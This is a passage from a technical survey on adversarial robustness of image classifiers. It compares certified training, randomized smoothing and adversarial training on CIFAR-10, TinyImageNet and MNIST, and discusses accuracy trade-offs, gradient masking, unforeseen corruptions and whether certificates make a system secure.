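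RRISE's certificate for a clean image applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, but the system in use returns the surrogate's answer. If an attacker alters the image, the smoothed classifier may keep its answer while the surrogate changes its own. The calibration does not rule this out, because an altered image is not a random draw from the test distribution. A system that needs the certified protection would still have to take the vote, though voting could take far fewer samples than computing a radius.

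Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, proposed by Lin and colleagues, estimates the vote without running the network on noisy copies. It treats most of the network as linear near the image and calculates how Gaussian noise would spread through it to the logits. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The method quickly draws 100,000 samples from this distribution and puts the share won by the top class into the usual radius formula. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, it took 1.4 seconds for a compact network, compared with 691 seconds for ordinary sampling.

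However, the resulting radii are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution but not the error from using it in place of the real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet approximation is close when the logits vary little under noise, but they do not reduce the radius to account for the remaining error. The theorem also does not cover the assumption that the network is linear near the image, which is doubtful under noise as heavy as σ = 0.5.

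Laplace-Bridged Smoothing's own results show how large the error can be. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, it reports a certified accuracy of 75.2% at a radius of 1.0, whereas ordinary sampling, which counts the actual votes, certified 0.0%. At σ = 0.5, this radius requires the correct class to win at least 97.7% of the votes.

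## What robust training costs in accuracy

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, and certified training lowers it more than adversarial training. Researchers have suggested that accuracy and robustness may conflict in the data itself, or that the training set or the network may be too small. In certified training, loose bounds may also push the network towards overly simple solutions. A shortage of data explains much of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, while the additional loss in certified training comes largely from making networks easy to bound.

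### The cost on one architecture

Papers often compare methods that use different networks and training schedules. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues instead tuned each method and trained the same network, CNN-7, with all of them. They measured empirical robust accuracy with AutoAttack for attack-trained networks, and with PGD and a verifier's own attack for certified ones.

| Dataset and ε | Training method | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
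|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 91.27% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
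| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 47.96% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

The PGD networks' certified accuracy is near zero only because the proofs timed out. At the two smaller limits, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by only one to three points, while MTL-IBP lowers it by about 12. At 8/255, the PGD and MTL-IBP networks are equally robust to the tested attacks, but the PGD network's clean accuracy is 24 points higher.

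The PGD result at 8/255 also understates what adversarial training can do. EDAC, a refinement of PGD training, reached 42.48% robust accuracy and 78.95% clean accuracy on the same benchmark. The largest adversarially trained network described earlier reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

### A conflict in the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

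Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 when y is +1, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

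Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other classifier escapes the conflict. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then under an ℓ∞ limit of 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The factor arises because attacked inputs from one class can look like unaltered inputs from the other. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input from class −1, those features point to +1, but 95% of the time the strong feature still points to −1. Unaltered inputs from class +1 show the same combination 5% of the time, when their strong feature is wrong. Each point of clean accuracy gained by trusting the weak features in these cases therefore lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points.

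More data cannot help here, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the data distribution. Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training on only the features most strongly correlated with the label produced a robust classifier. Adding weakly correlated features raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

It is less clear that photographs contain such a strong conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) cites proofs of an inherent trade-off in certain linear regression and binary classification problems, but also a 2020 result that the trade-off disappears when the data are well separated. In the toy example of Zhang and colleagues, inputs of opposite classes lie next to each other, so the conflict is unavoidable. If inputs of different classes were always more than 2ε apart, their perturbation sets would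 not overlap, and a perfectly accurate and robust classifier would exist.

On CIFAR-10, any conflict between clean accuracy and robustness at 8/255 seems mild at the robustness reached so far. The best adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy less than two percentage points below what Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training, though on a different network. The conflict could be worse at higher robustness, because attacks at 8/255 sometimes change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

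Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared networks from six certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found that none of them certified 2,350 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures were independent, there would be about 35 such images. Some images may be inherently hard to classify robustly, but the methods may also share a weakness, since all six use interval bounds on the same architecture.

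### Too little data

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of different sizes, using ℓ2-bounded attacks. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the attacked images served as extra training data. The benefit shrank as the subsets grew, and on the full datasets the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

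A shortage of data could still explain the gap, even though the gap opened as images were added, because these experiments stopped at the size of the original datasets. With generated images, an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 gained about eight points of clean accuracy. The training recipe changed too, but a gain this large suggests that 50,000 images are too few for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training may need fewer images to do well, which would explain why its accuracy improves sooner as images are added.

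Training on interval bounds (IBP) shows less sign of a data shortage. Mao and colleagues found that models trained with settings from earlier papers often overfitted, so they added an L1 penalty on the weights. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best penalty raised certified accuracy only from 55.45% to 55.99% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. At 8/255, IBP did best with no penalty. Overfitting therefore cannot account for a loss of more than 20 points of clean accuracy.

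### Limited capacity

A robust classifier may need a more complicated decision boundary, and so a larger network. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reached 99.18% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training. Mao and colleagues attribute the small gap to sufficient capacity. But MNIST is also a much easier task, so this result does not isolate the effect of capacity.

Limited network capacity alone probably does not explain why certified training loses more accuracy than adversarial training. At 2/255, CNN-7 is ten points more accurate when trained with PGD than with MTL-IBP, and it also withstands more of the tested attacks. The network can therefore represent a more accurate classifier that appears at least as robust. However, a network might still need more neurons for a verifier to be able to certify it.

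Kaulen and colleagues tested networks of different widths and depths at 2/255. A wider CNN-7 gave very good combinations of clean and certified accuracy, but the standard CNN-7 still produced more than half of the best results for SABR. They gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image in this experiment, which may have favoured smaller networks.

Certified networks may also leave some of their capacity unused. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons active on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training could keep more neurons active at large ε, but none of the certified methods did.

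### Regularisation from loose bounds

The next table shows how much each network's certified accuracy at 2/255 depends on the verifier, with the loosest verifier on the left. Mao and colleagues trained all three networks on the same CIFAR-10 images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified with IBP | Certified with CROWN-IBP | Certified with a complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
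| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Plain interval bounds can certify almost all of the provable robustness of the IBP network, but almost none of the MTL-IBP network's. Giving up tight interval bounds raises clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 8. Both networks use the same dataset and architecture, so much of the clean accuracy lost in IBP training comes from the regularisation needed to make its bounds tight.

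Mao and colleagues also estimated the tightness of the interval bounds by dividing the width of the best possible bound by the width of the IBP bound. At small ε, methods with looser final bounds always had higher certified accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The TinyImageNet experiment by Melis and colleagues, which varied the weight on the interval loss within one method, is consistent with this pattern.

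At 8/255, networks with similarly tight bounds can have quite different certified accuracies, and weakening the regularisation can make robustness impossible to prove. Accordingly, the best MTL-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues found gave the interval loss a weight of only 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255, but 0.22 to 0.5 at 8/255.

De Palma showed that distilling from attack-trained teachers avoids some of the drop in accuracy, even with mixed losses. However, the students' clean accuracy stayed well below their teachers' at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

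### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most certified methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on the setting used in each paper. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare curves, each made up of the networks from one method that no other network from that method beats on both measures. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search three times, with 100 configurations per run. The search used fast, incomplete verifiers, and the researchers then ran a complete verifier on selected networks from the curve for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

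The table compares the CTBENCH results with those of networks chosen from the new curves to match or improve on them. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Method | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
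| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
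| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Tuning improves older methods considerably. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gains almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four points of certified accuracy. One reason is that Kaulen and colleagues restored κ, a weight on the clean loss that later work had dropped. In the IBP settings they list for 8/255, κ ended between 0.64 and 0.76, so most of the weight was on unaltered images.

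Progress at 8/255 has stalled. The highest certified accuracy is 35.74% for MTL-IBP and 35.35% for IBP, a method from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues would treat this 0.39-point gap as insignificant, because changing the random seed can produce differences of up to 0.5 points. Above about 59% clean accuracy, the combined curve consists only of IBP and CROWN-IBP networks.

SABR and MTL-IBP suit different priorities at the smaller perturbation limits. On TinyImageNet, the SABR network with the highest clean accuracy has 42.27% clean and 23.13% certified accuracy, while the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy has 39.75% and 30.67%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reaches 83.10% clean accuracy with 60.03% certified, while MTL-IBP's highest clean accuracy is 81.54%, with 62.82% certified. Their highest certified accuracies there are nearly equal, at 64.49% for SABR and 64.61% for MTL-IBP.

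### Tuning on the test set

These figures are too optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. They call this practice problematic and measured its effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating the search with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. The networks tuned this way gave a strictly worse curve for every method at 2/255 and nearly always did worse at 8/255. If the final networks also trained without the held-out images, the smaller training set would explain part of the drop.

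Comparing curves also takes a lot of computation. At 2/255, the search for MTL-IBP took 237 hours on one GPU, and verifying ten networks from its curve took another 1,315 hours. Verification took 1,590 hours for SABR but 226 for IBP, whose networks are easier to certify. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR, and left the curves almost unchanged.

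### Choosing between two models on one curve

The IBP curve for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 includes one network with 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, and another with 50.98% and 35.35%. Call them A and B. The better choice depends on the share q of inputs that an attacker alters. If attacks fall on images at random and succeed whenever the image has no certificate, then

expected accuracy = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · certified accuracy

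With 10% of inputs attacked, A scores 58.8% and B 49.4%. With 90% attacked, A scores 31.7% and B 36.9%. B is 7.02 points more accurate than A on attacked inputs and 11.22 points less accurate on the rest, so the two are equal when 11.22/(11.22 + 7.02), or about 62%, of inputs are attacked. A third network on the curve, with 56.87% accuracy on unattacked inputs and 32.83% on attacked ones, beats both when between about 54% and 70% of inputs are attacked.

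B becomes more attractive if mistakes under attack do more harm. If each one does ten times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the break-even point between A and B falls to q = 11.22/(11.22 + 70.2), or about 14%.

The choice between A and B matters only to someone who needs a proof of robustness. The PGD-trained CNN-7 in CTBENCH has 78.71% clean accuracy and 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, so anyone willing to rely on accuracy measured under tested attacks would prefer it to both, however often attacks occur.

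## Whether robustness carries over to attacks not seen in training

An attack can be new because it searches the same perturbation set more effectively, allows larger perturbations, measures them in a different norm, or changes the image in a way that no norm describes well, such as rotating it. A certificate guarantees that no search method will succeed within the same perturbation set on the inputs it covers. It gives no guarantee against larger perturbations and usually only a weak one in another norm. An ordinary certificate gives no useful guarantee against rotations, weather effects and similar changes. Tests show that certified training improves robustness to some of these changes and reduces it to others.

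### New search methods and gradient masking

The MTL-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 64.41% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 2/255 will keep at least that accuracy on the same test images under any new attack within that limit. An adversarially trained network has no such guarantee, so its measured robustness can fall when someone finds a better attack.

Many defences have later failed because of gradient masking, where damaging inputs exist but the gradient does not lead an attack to them. Suppose a network gives three classes the raw scores 8, 5 and 2. Multiplying its last layer by 100 changes these to 800, 500 and 200. The network still gives every image the same label, so it is no more robust. But the probability of the runner-up class is now about e⁻³⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also zero, and PGD does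 not move. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to catch such failures without tuning for each network. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio:

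(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5 before and after the multiplication, so scaling the scores no longer hides the gradient. Another attack looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The last attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

PGD-trained networks have kept most of their robustness under attacks not seen in training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and has about 44% under AutoAttack. TRADES fell from 56.6% to about 53%. Many other defences that Croce and Hein tested lost more than ten percentage points. Mao and colleagues say this record is why many certified methods use PGD in their own training.

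AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker can design a new attack for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2020 for thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them. A good AutoAttack score is therefore stronger evidence that a model is robust if it was trained with plain PGD training, which researchers have attacked for years, than if it uses a new defence with unusual components.

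Certified training also makes attacks more reliable as tests of robustness. A ReLU that is active at some points of the perturbation set and inactive at others creates a kink in the loss that can mislead gradient-based attacks. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of such neurons by sampling 50 points around each image. The share was lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training, and lower still with certified training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, an IBP network had about a third as many switching neurons as one trained with EDAC, the refinement of PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only about 1% of the IBP network's neurons switched, and its accuracy under attack was just 0.11 percentage points above its certified accuracy.

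The benchmark shows how much stronger future attacks would have to be before the certified network became the safer choice. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the TAPS-trained network is already safer than the PGD-trained one, since its certified accuracy is 93.95% and the PGD-trained network scores 93.83% under AutoAttack. EDAC scores 95.02% under attack, so a new attack would have to lower its accuracy by about one point to match the TAPS figure. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a new attack would have to defeat the PGD-trained network on another 8% of the test images to bring it down to the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. At 8/255, the gap is only half a point for PGD training, but it is seven points for EDAC and far more for the largest adversarially trained networks.

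The proof covers only images with certificates. A better attack might defeat images that survive AutoAttack but have no certificate, just as it might defeat images classified by an attack-trained network.

A smoothing certificate also applies only to the vote over noisy copies of an image, not to the base model. An operator who certifies the vote but then runs the base model once per image to save time has no certified protection.

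### Larger alterations

A certified radius of 0.64 does not guarantee that an image will keep its label under an alteration of length 0.65. It may well keep it, since the certified radius is only a lower bound. Developers can train with a larger limit than they intend to certify. Mao and colleagues used a training limit of 0.2 for all their MNIST networks intended for ε = 0.1, and the best settings for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 used a training limit of 3/255. This helps to certify more images at the smaller limit, but any claim about the larger limit needs its own certificate.

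Attacks can show how soon protection ends beyond the certified radius. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest changes to an image that would make smoothed ResNet-18 networks misclassify it. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their own attack succeeded on 91% of images, with changes typically 56% larger than the certified radius. The smallest successful changes that PGD found were typically 72% larger than the radius. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the true robust radius is therefore between the certified radius and about 1.6 times that radius.

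The corresponding excess was 82% on MNIST and 127% on ImageNet. The higher ImageNet figure allows for more unproven robustness, but the attack may have worked less well there, since it succeeded on only 63% of images.

### Other norms

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, though often with a very small radius. An ℓ2 certificate covers every ℓ∞ change of size s to d pixel values only if its radius is at least s√d. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

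In the other direction, an alteration of ℓ2 length r can change a single value by as much as r, but no more. An ℓ∞ certificate of size ε therefore covers ℓ2 alterations up to length ε, but not longer ones without further information. The table gives both conversions, with ImageNet images at their usual size of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Certificate | What it implies on CIFAR-10 | What it implies on ImageNet |
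|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ∞ limit of 2.3/255 | ℓ∞ limit of 0.33/255 |
| ℓ2 radius of 1.0 | ℓ∞ limit of 4.6/255 | ℓ∞ limit of 0.66/255 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 | ℓ2 radius of 0.008 | ℓ2 radius of 0.008 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | ℓ2 radius of 0.031 | ℓ2 radius of 0.031 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is too small to cover a change of 1/255 to every pixel value. Covering the common ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, well above the 3.8 that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 1.0. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 is also weak against ℓ2 attacks because it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, while the usual target for Lipschitz networks is at least 36/255, or 0.141.

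Methods built for one norm also do badly when adapted to another. Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 networks with published results for adaptive randomized smoothing, which they describe as the best smoothing method for ℓ∞. At radius 2/255, the smoothing method's highest certified accuracy was 51.98%, compared with 64.41% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the figures were 14.57% and 35.41%.

Interval bounds are too loose for ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 1 could change any one pixel by the full 1, so the interval for each pixel would have to run from 0 to 1. The resulting box contains every possible image, and a classifier certified on it would have to give them all the same label. Lipschitz networks certify ℓ2 radii on ImageNet without sampling, so Mao and colleagues go too far in concluding that no scalable deterministic training method exists for norms other than ℓ∞. Their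 conclusion does fit methods that pass bounds through a network layer by layer.

A developer who expects several kinds of attack can train for all of them, but Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that robustness in one norm can conflict with robustness in another. They used data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, where an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the 10,000 weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes may add up to 2, can reverse the strong feature by moving it between +1 and −1. Spreading the same total over the weak features would move their average by only 0.0002, far less than its distance of 0.03 from zero.

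A classifier can therefore resist the ℓ∞ attack by relying on the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attack by relying on the weak ones, but it cannot resist both. Suppose an input has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. It may come from class +1 after an ℓ∞ attack or from class −1 after an ℓ1 attack, and nothing in the input shows which. If the attacker can choose either norm for each input, no classifier can do much better than 50% accuracy.

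Tramèr and Boneh also tested two ways to train against several attacks. One runs every attack on each image and trains on the most damaging result, and the other trains on all the results. With three norms and ten PGD steps for each, the methods need about 31 and 33 forward and backward passes per update, respectively, compared with 11 for one norm. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network trained this way was as robust to each attack as a network trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy under attack, which they traced to gradient masking. Training with an inner attack in one norm can thus mask the gradients that an attack in another norm uses.

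Certified training faces the same trade-off between norms. *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) introduced CURE, which trains on certified losses for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together and aligns their bounds. In the most favourable CIFAR-10 setting, CURE raised union accuracy, the share of images robust in both norms, by more than 20 points over earlier certified training. It also improved robustness to geometric changes outside both norms by up to about seven points. The large gain in union accuracy partly reflects a weak baseline, since a network trained for one norm may certify almost nothing in the other. But it shows that developers can obtain certificates for several norms at once if they choose the norms before training.

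### Changes that no norm describes well

Many ordinary changes to an image are large in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical white stroke 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the side turns 20 black pixels white and 20 white pixels black. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 length of √40, or about 6.3, although the digit looks the same. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the pixel range has an ℓ∞ size of 25.5/255 and an ℓ2 length of 5.5. None of the certificates described so far covers changes this large.

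Researchers can define a different perturbation set, such as all rotations up to a given angle, and certify robustness to that instead. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites deterministic training methods for geometric transformations. Such a certificate is as strong as any other, but the developer still has to anticipate the transformation and describe it mathematically, which is far harder for rain or dirt on a lens than for rotation.

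Robustness to these changes has to be measured when no certificate covers them. Mao and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between certified and attack-trained networks. They tested MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 on MNIST-C, a test set with 15 kinds of corruption that none of the networks had seen in training. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean images.

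Certified training improved on ordinary training for most corruptions, especially local ones such as blur, noise and pixelation. It did particularly well on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with a stripe across them. Both failed on changes in brightness, where ordinary training did better. The ε = 0.3 networks are certified to classify over 93% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.3 in each pixel, so only larger changes can cause a large drop in accuracy.

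The paper is not quite consistent about how often certified training does harm. In one place it says that certified training fails to improve on ordinary training only for brightness. Elsewhere it adds contrast, and concludes that certified training either greatly improves or significantly worsens performance, depending on the corruption. Certified training mostly failed on corruptions where adversarial training was also no better than ordinary training. Mao and colleagues suggest that these corruptions conflict with robustness to small changes, and that certified training regularises the network more than random corruptions require.

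Two other findings suggest that certificates are not a general measure of robustness. The network with the highest certified accuracy was not reliably the best on corrupted images, and changing the training limit ε made little difference for most corruptions. If certified training made networks robust in general, differences in certified accuracy and ε should each have had a clearer effect.

The same researchers report that certified networks also generalise better than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs. Their score divides accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, so a network with a better score doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. The division changes little on MNIST, where all the networks have a clean accuracy above 98%. On CIFAR-10, however, the MTL-IBP network trained at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, compared with 91.27% for ordinary training.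 If the certified network kept 90% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary one only 60%, the certified network would have the better score but would label 49% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 55% for the ordinary one.

Results for adversarial training vary in the same way. *MNIST-C* (2019) found that adversarial training lowered average performance on its corrupted digits, even though it greatly improved performance on CIFAR-10-C. The 2025 survey of visual foundation models also cites evidence that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on some datasets that differ from the training data.

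*A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (2022) found that smoothed networks are vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions, such as weather effects, which change large areas of an image gradually. A likely reason is that Gaussian noise hides fine detail, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog alters. The paper's method, FourierMix, trains on images altered across a wider range of frequencies and rewards consistent predictions under noise. It significantly increased certified robustness on several corruption benchmarks. But these certificates only cover small changes to an image that is already foggy. They don't guarantee that adding the fog leaves the predicted label unchanged.

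Corruptions differ from attacks because nobody chooses them to cause an error. The ImageNet-UA benchmark includes eighteen unforeseen attacks, in which an attacker optimises changes outside the usual norms, such as fog or snow. In tests on this benchmark, robustness in the usual norms poorly predicted robustness against these attacks, and some other training strategies did better than standard adversarial training.

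In 2020, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried to cover such attacks by training on a broader perturbation set. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, measures distance using a neural network's internal activations, which agrees better with human judgements of similarity than pixel norms do. The inner attack may change an image in any way that stays within a set perceptual distance. They tested the resulting networks on ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial, colour and JPEG attacks, none of which was used in training. The share of images that withstood all five was more than double that of the next best network. This is the best evidence here that adversarial training can protect against unforeseen attacks. A certificate for this perturbation set would be hard to compute, because it would have to bound both the classifier and the network that measures the distance.

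Training on an unusual attack often protects only against similar attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with a coloured geometric pattern laid over half of the training images. The networks were then robust to new pattern shapes but not to new colours. Six people labelled similar images with over 93% accuracy even when the pattern was strongest. *MNIST-C* reports a similar result for digits. Fine-tuning on one corruption easily restored full accuracy on that corruption, but training on all but one corruption raised average accuracy on the omitted one only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

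*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that robust training changes which features a network can use, because a feature has to stay predictive after every allowed perturbation. A feature that stays predictive under small pixel changes may not do so when the colour or lighting changes. In earlier work cited by Zimmerli and colleagues, shifting only hue and saturation reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

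Robustness can also be harmful when a change to an image alters what it shows. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people no longer recognised some altered images as the original class, but a network certified at 8/255 would have to keep the original label on them.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The model's label for the original input may also be wrong. Like Sun and colleagues in their critique of ACR, they point to a constant classifier, which is useless but gets a certificate for every input.

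An attacked image can also have a certificate. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a certified radius of 0.5. An attacker alters it by a distance of 1.2, and the system labels the result a dog with a certified radius of 0.3. Both certificates are correct, but the operator sees only the altered image and its certificate, which don't reveal the attack. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is a useful signal in deployment. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other protections, leaving the system open to rotations, planted backdoors and theft of the model.

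The usual test measures account for part of this criticism. Certified accuracy counts wrong labels as failures, so the constant classifier would score only 10% on CIFAR-10. If the test images are representative of the clean images a system will receive, certified accuracy is also a valid estimate of the share of these images that will keep the correct label under any attack within the limit.

An operator can also use a certificate to rule out that an attack changed the prediction for a single image, provided that the attacker's limit is known. Suppose no attack can move an image further than 0.5, and a received image has a certified radius of 0.6. The original lies within 0.5 of the received image, so the system must give both the same label. That label may still be wrong, but only if the system would have misclassified the original as well. Cullen and colleagues accept that a bounded attacker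 cannot change a certified prediction. Their objection is strongest where nothing enforces the bound. SmoothMix finds confidently misclassified points at an ℓ2 distance of 5, so an attacker who ignores the limit can reach images where the wrong answer looks secure.

The earlier study of smoothed networks raises a more direct concern that certificates can help an attacker by showing which regions contain no errors and can be skipped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an attack that used certificates found errors at a median distance of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, its median was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for PGD, but it succeeded on 63% of images and PGD on 82%. Each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so part of the ImageNet difference may be because the certificate-based attack succeeded on easier images. This attack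 also did better than PGD in a smaller test on an MNIST network certified with IBP.

Cullen and colleagues state that none of these attacks broke a certificate, and every error they found lay outside the certified region. But the certificates helped the attacks more quickly find errors just outside that region, where an alteration may still be too small for a person to notice. The researchers advise operators to release only the predicted class. Withholding the radius alone would not be enough, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and σ can calculate it, and the attack kept its advantage even when σ was only an estimate.

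This advice helps only against some attackers. The tests assumed an attacker who can compute gradients through the model, and someone with that much access can usually compute the certificates too. Secrecy matters more when outsiders can only send images to a system and read its answers. They could still train a copy of the model and attack that, though this would take much more work. Publishing a system's average certified accuracy is less risky than attaching a radius to each answer, because an attacker can't use the average to locate the errors around a particular image.
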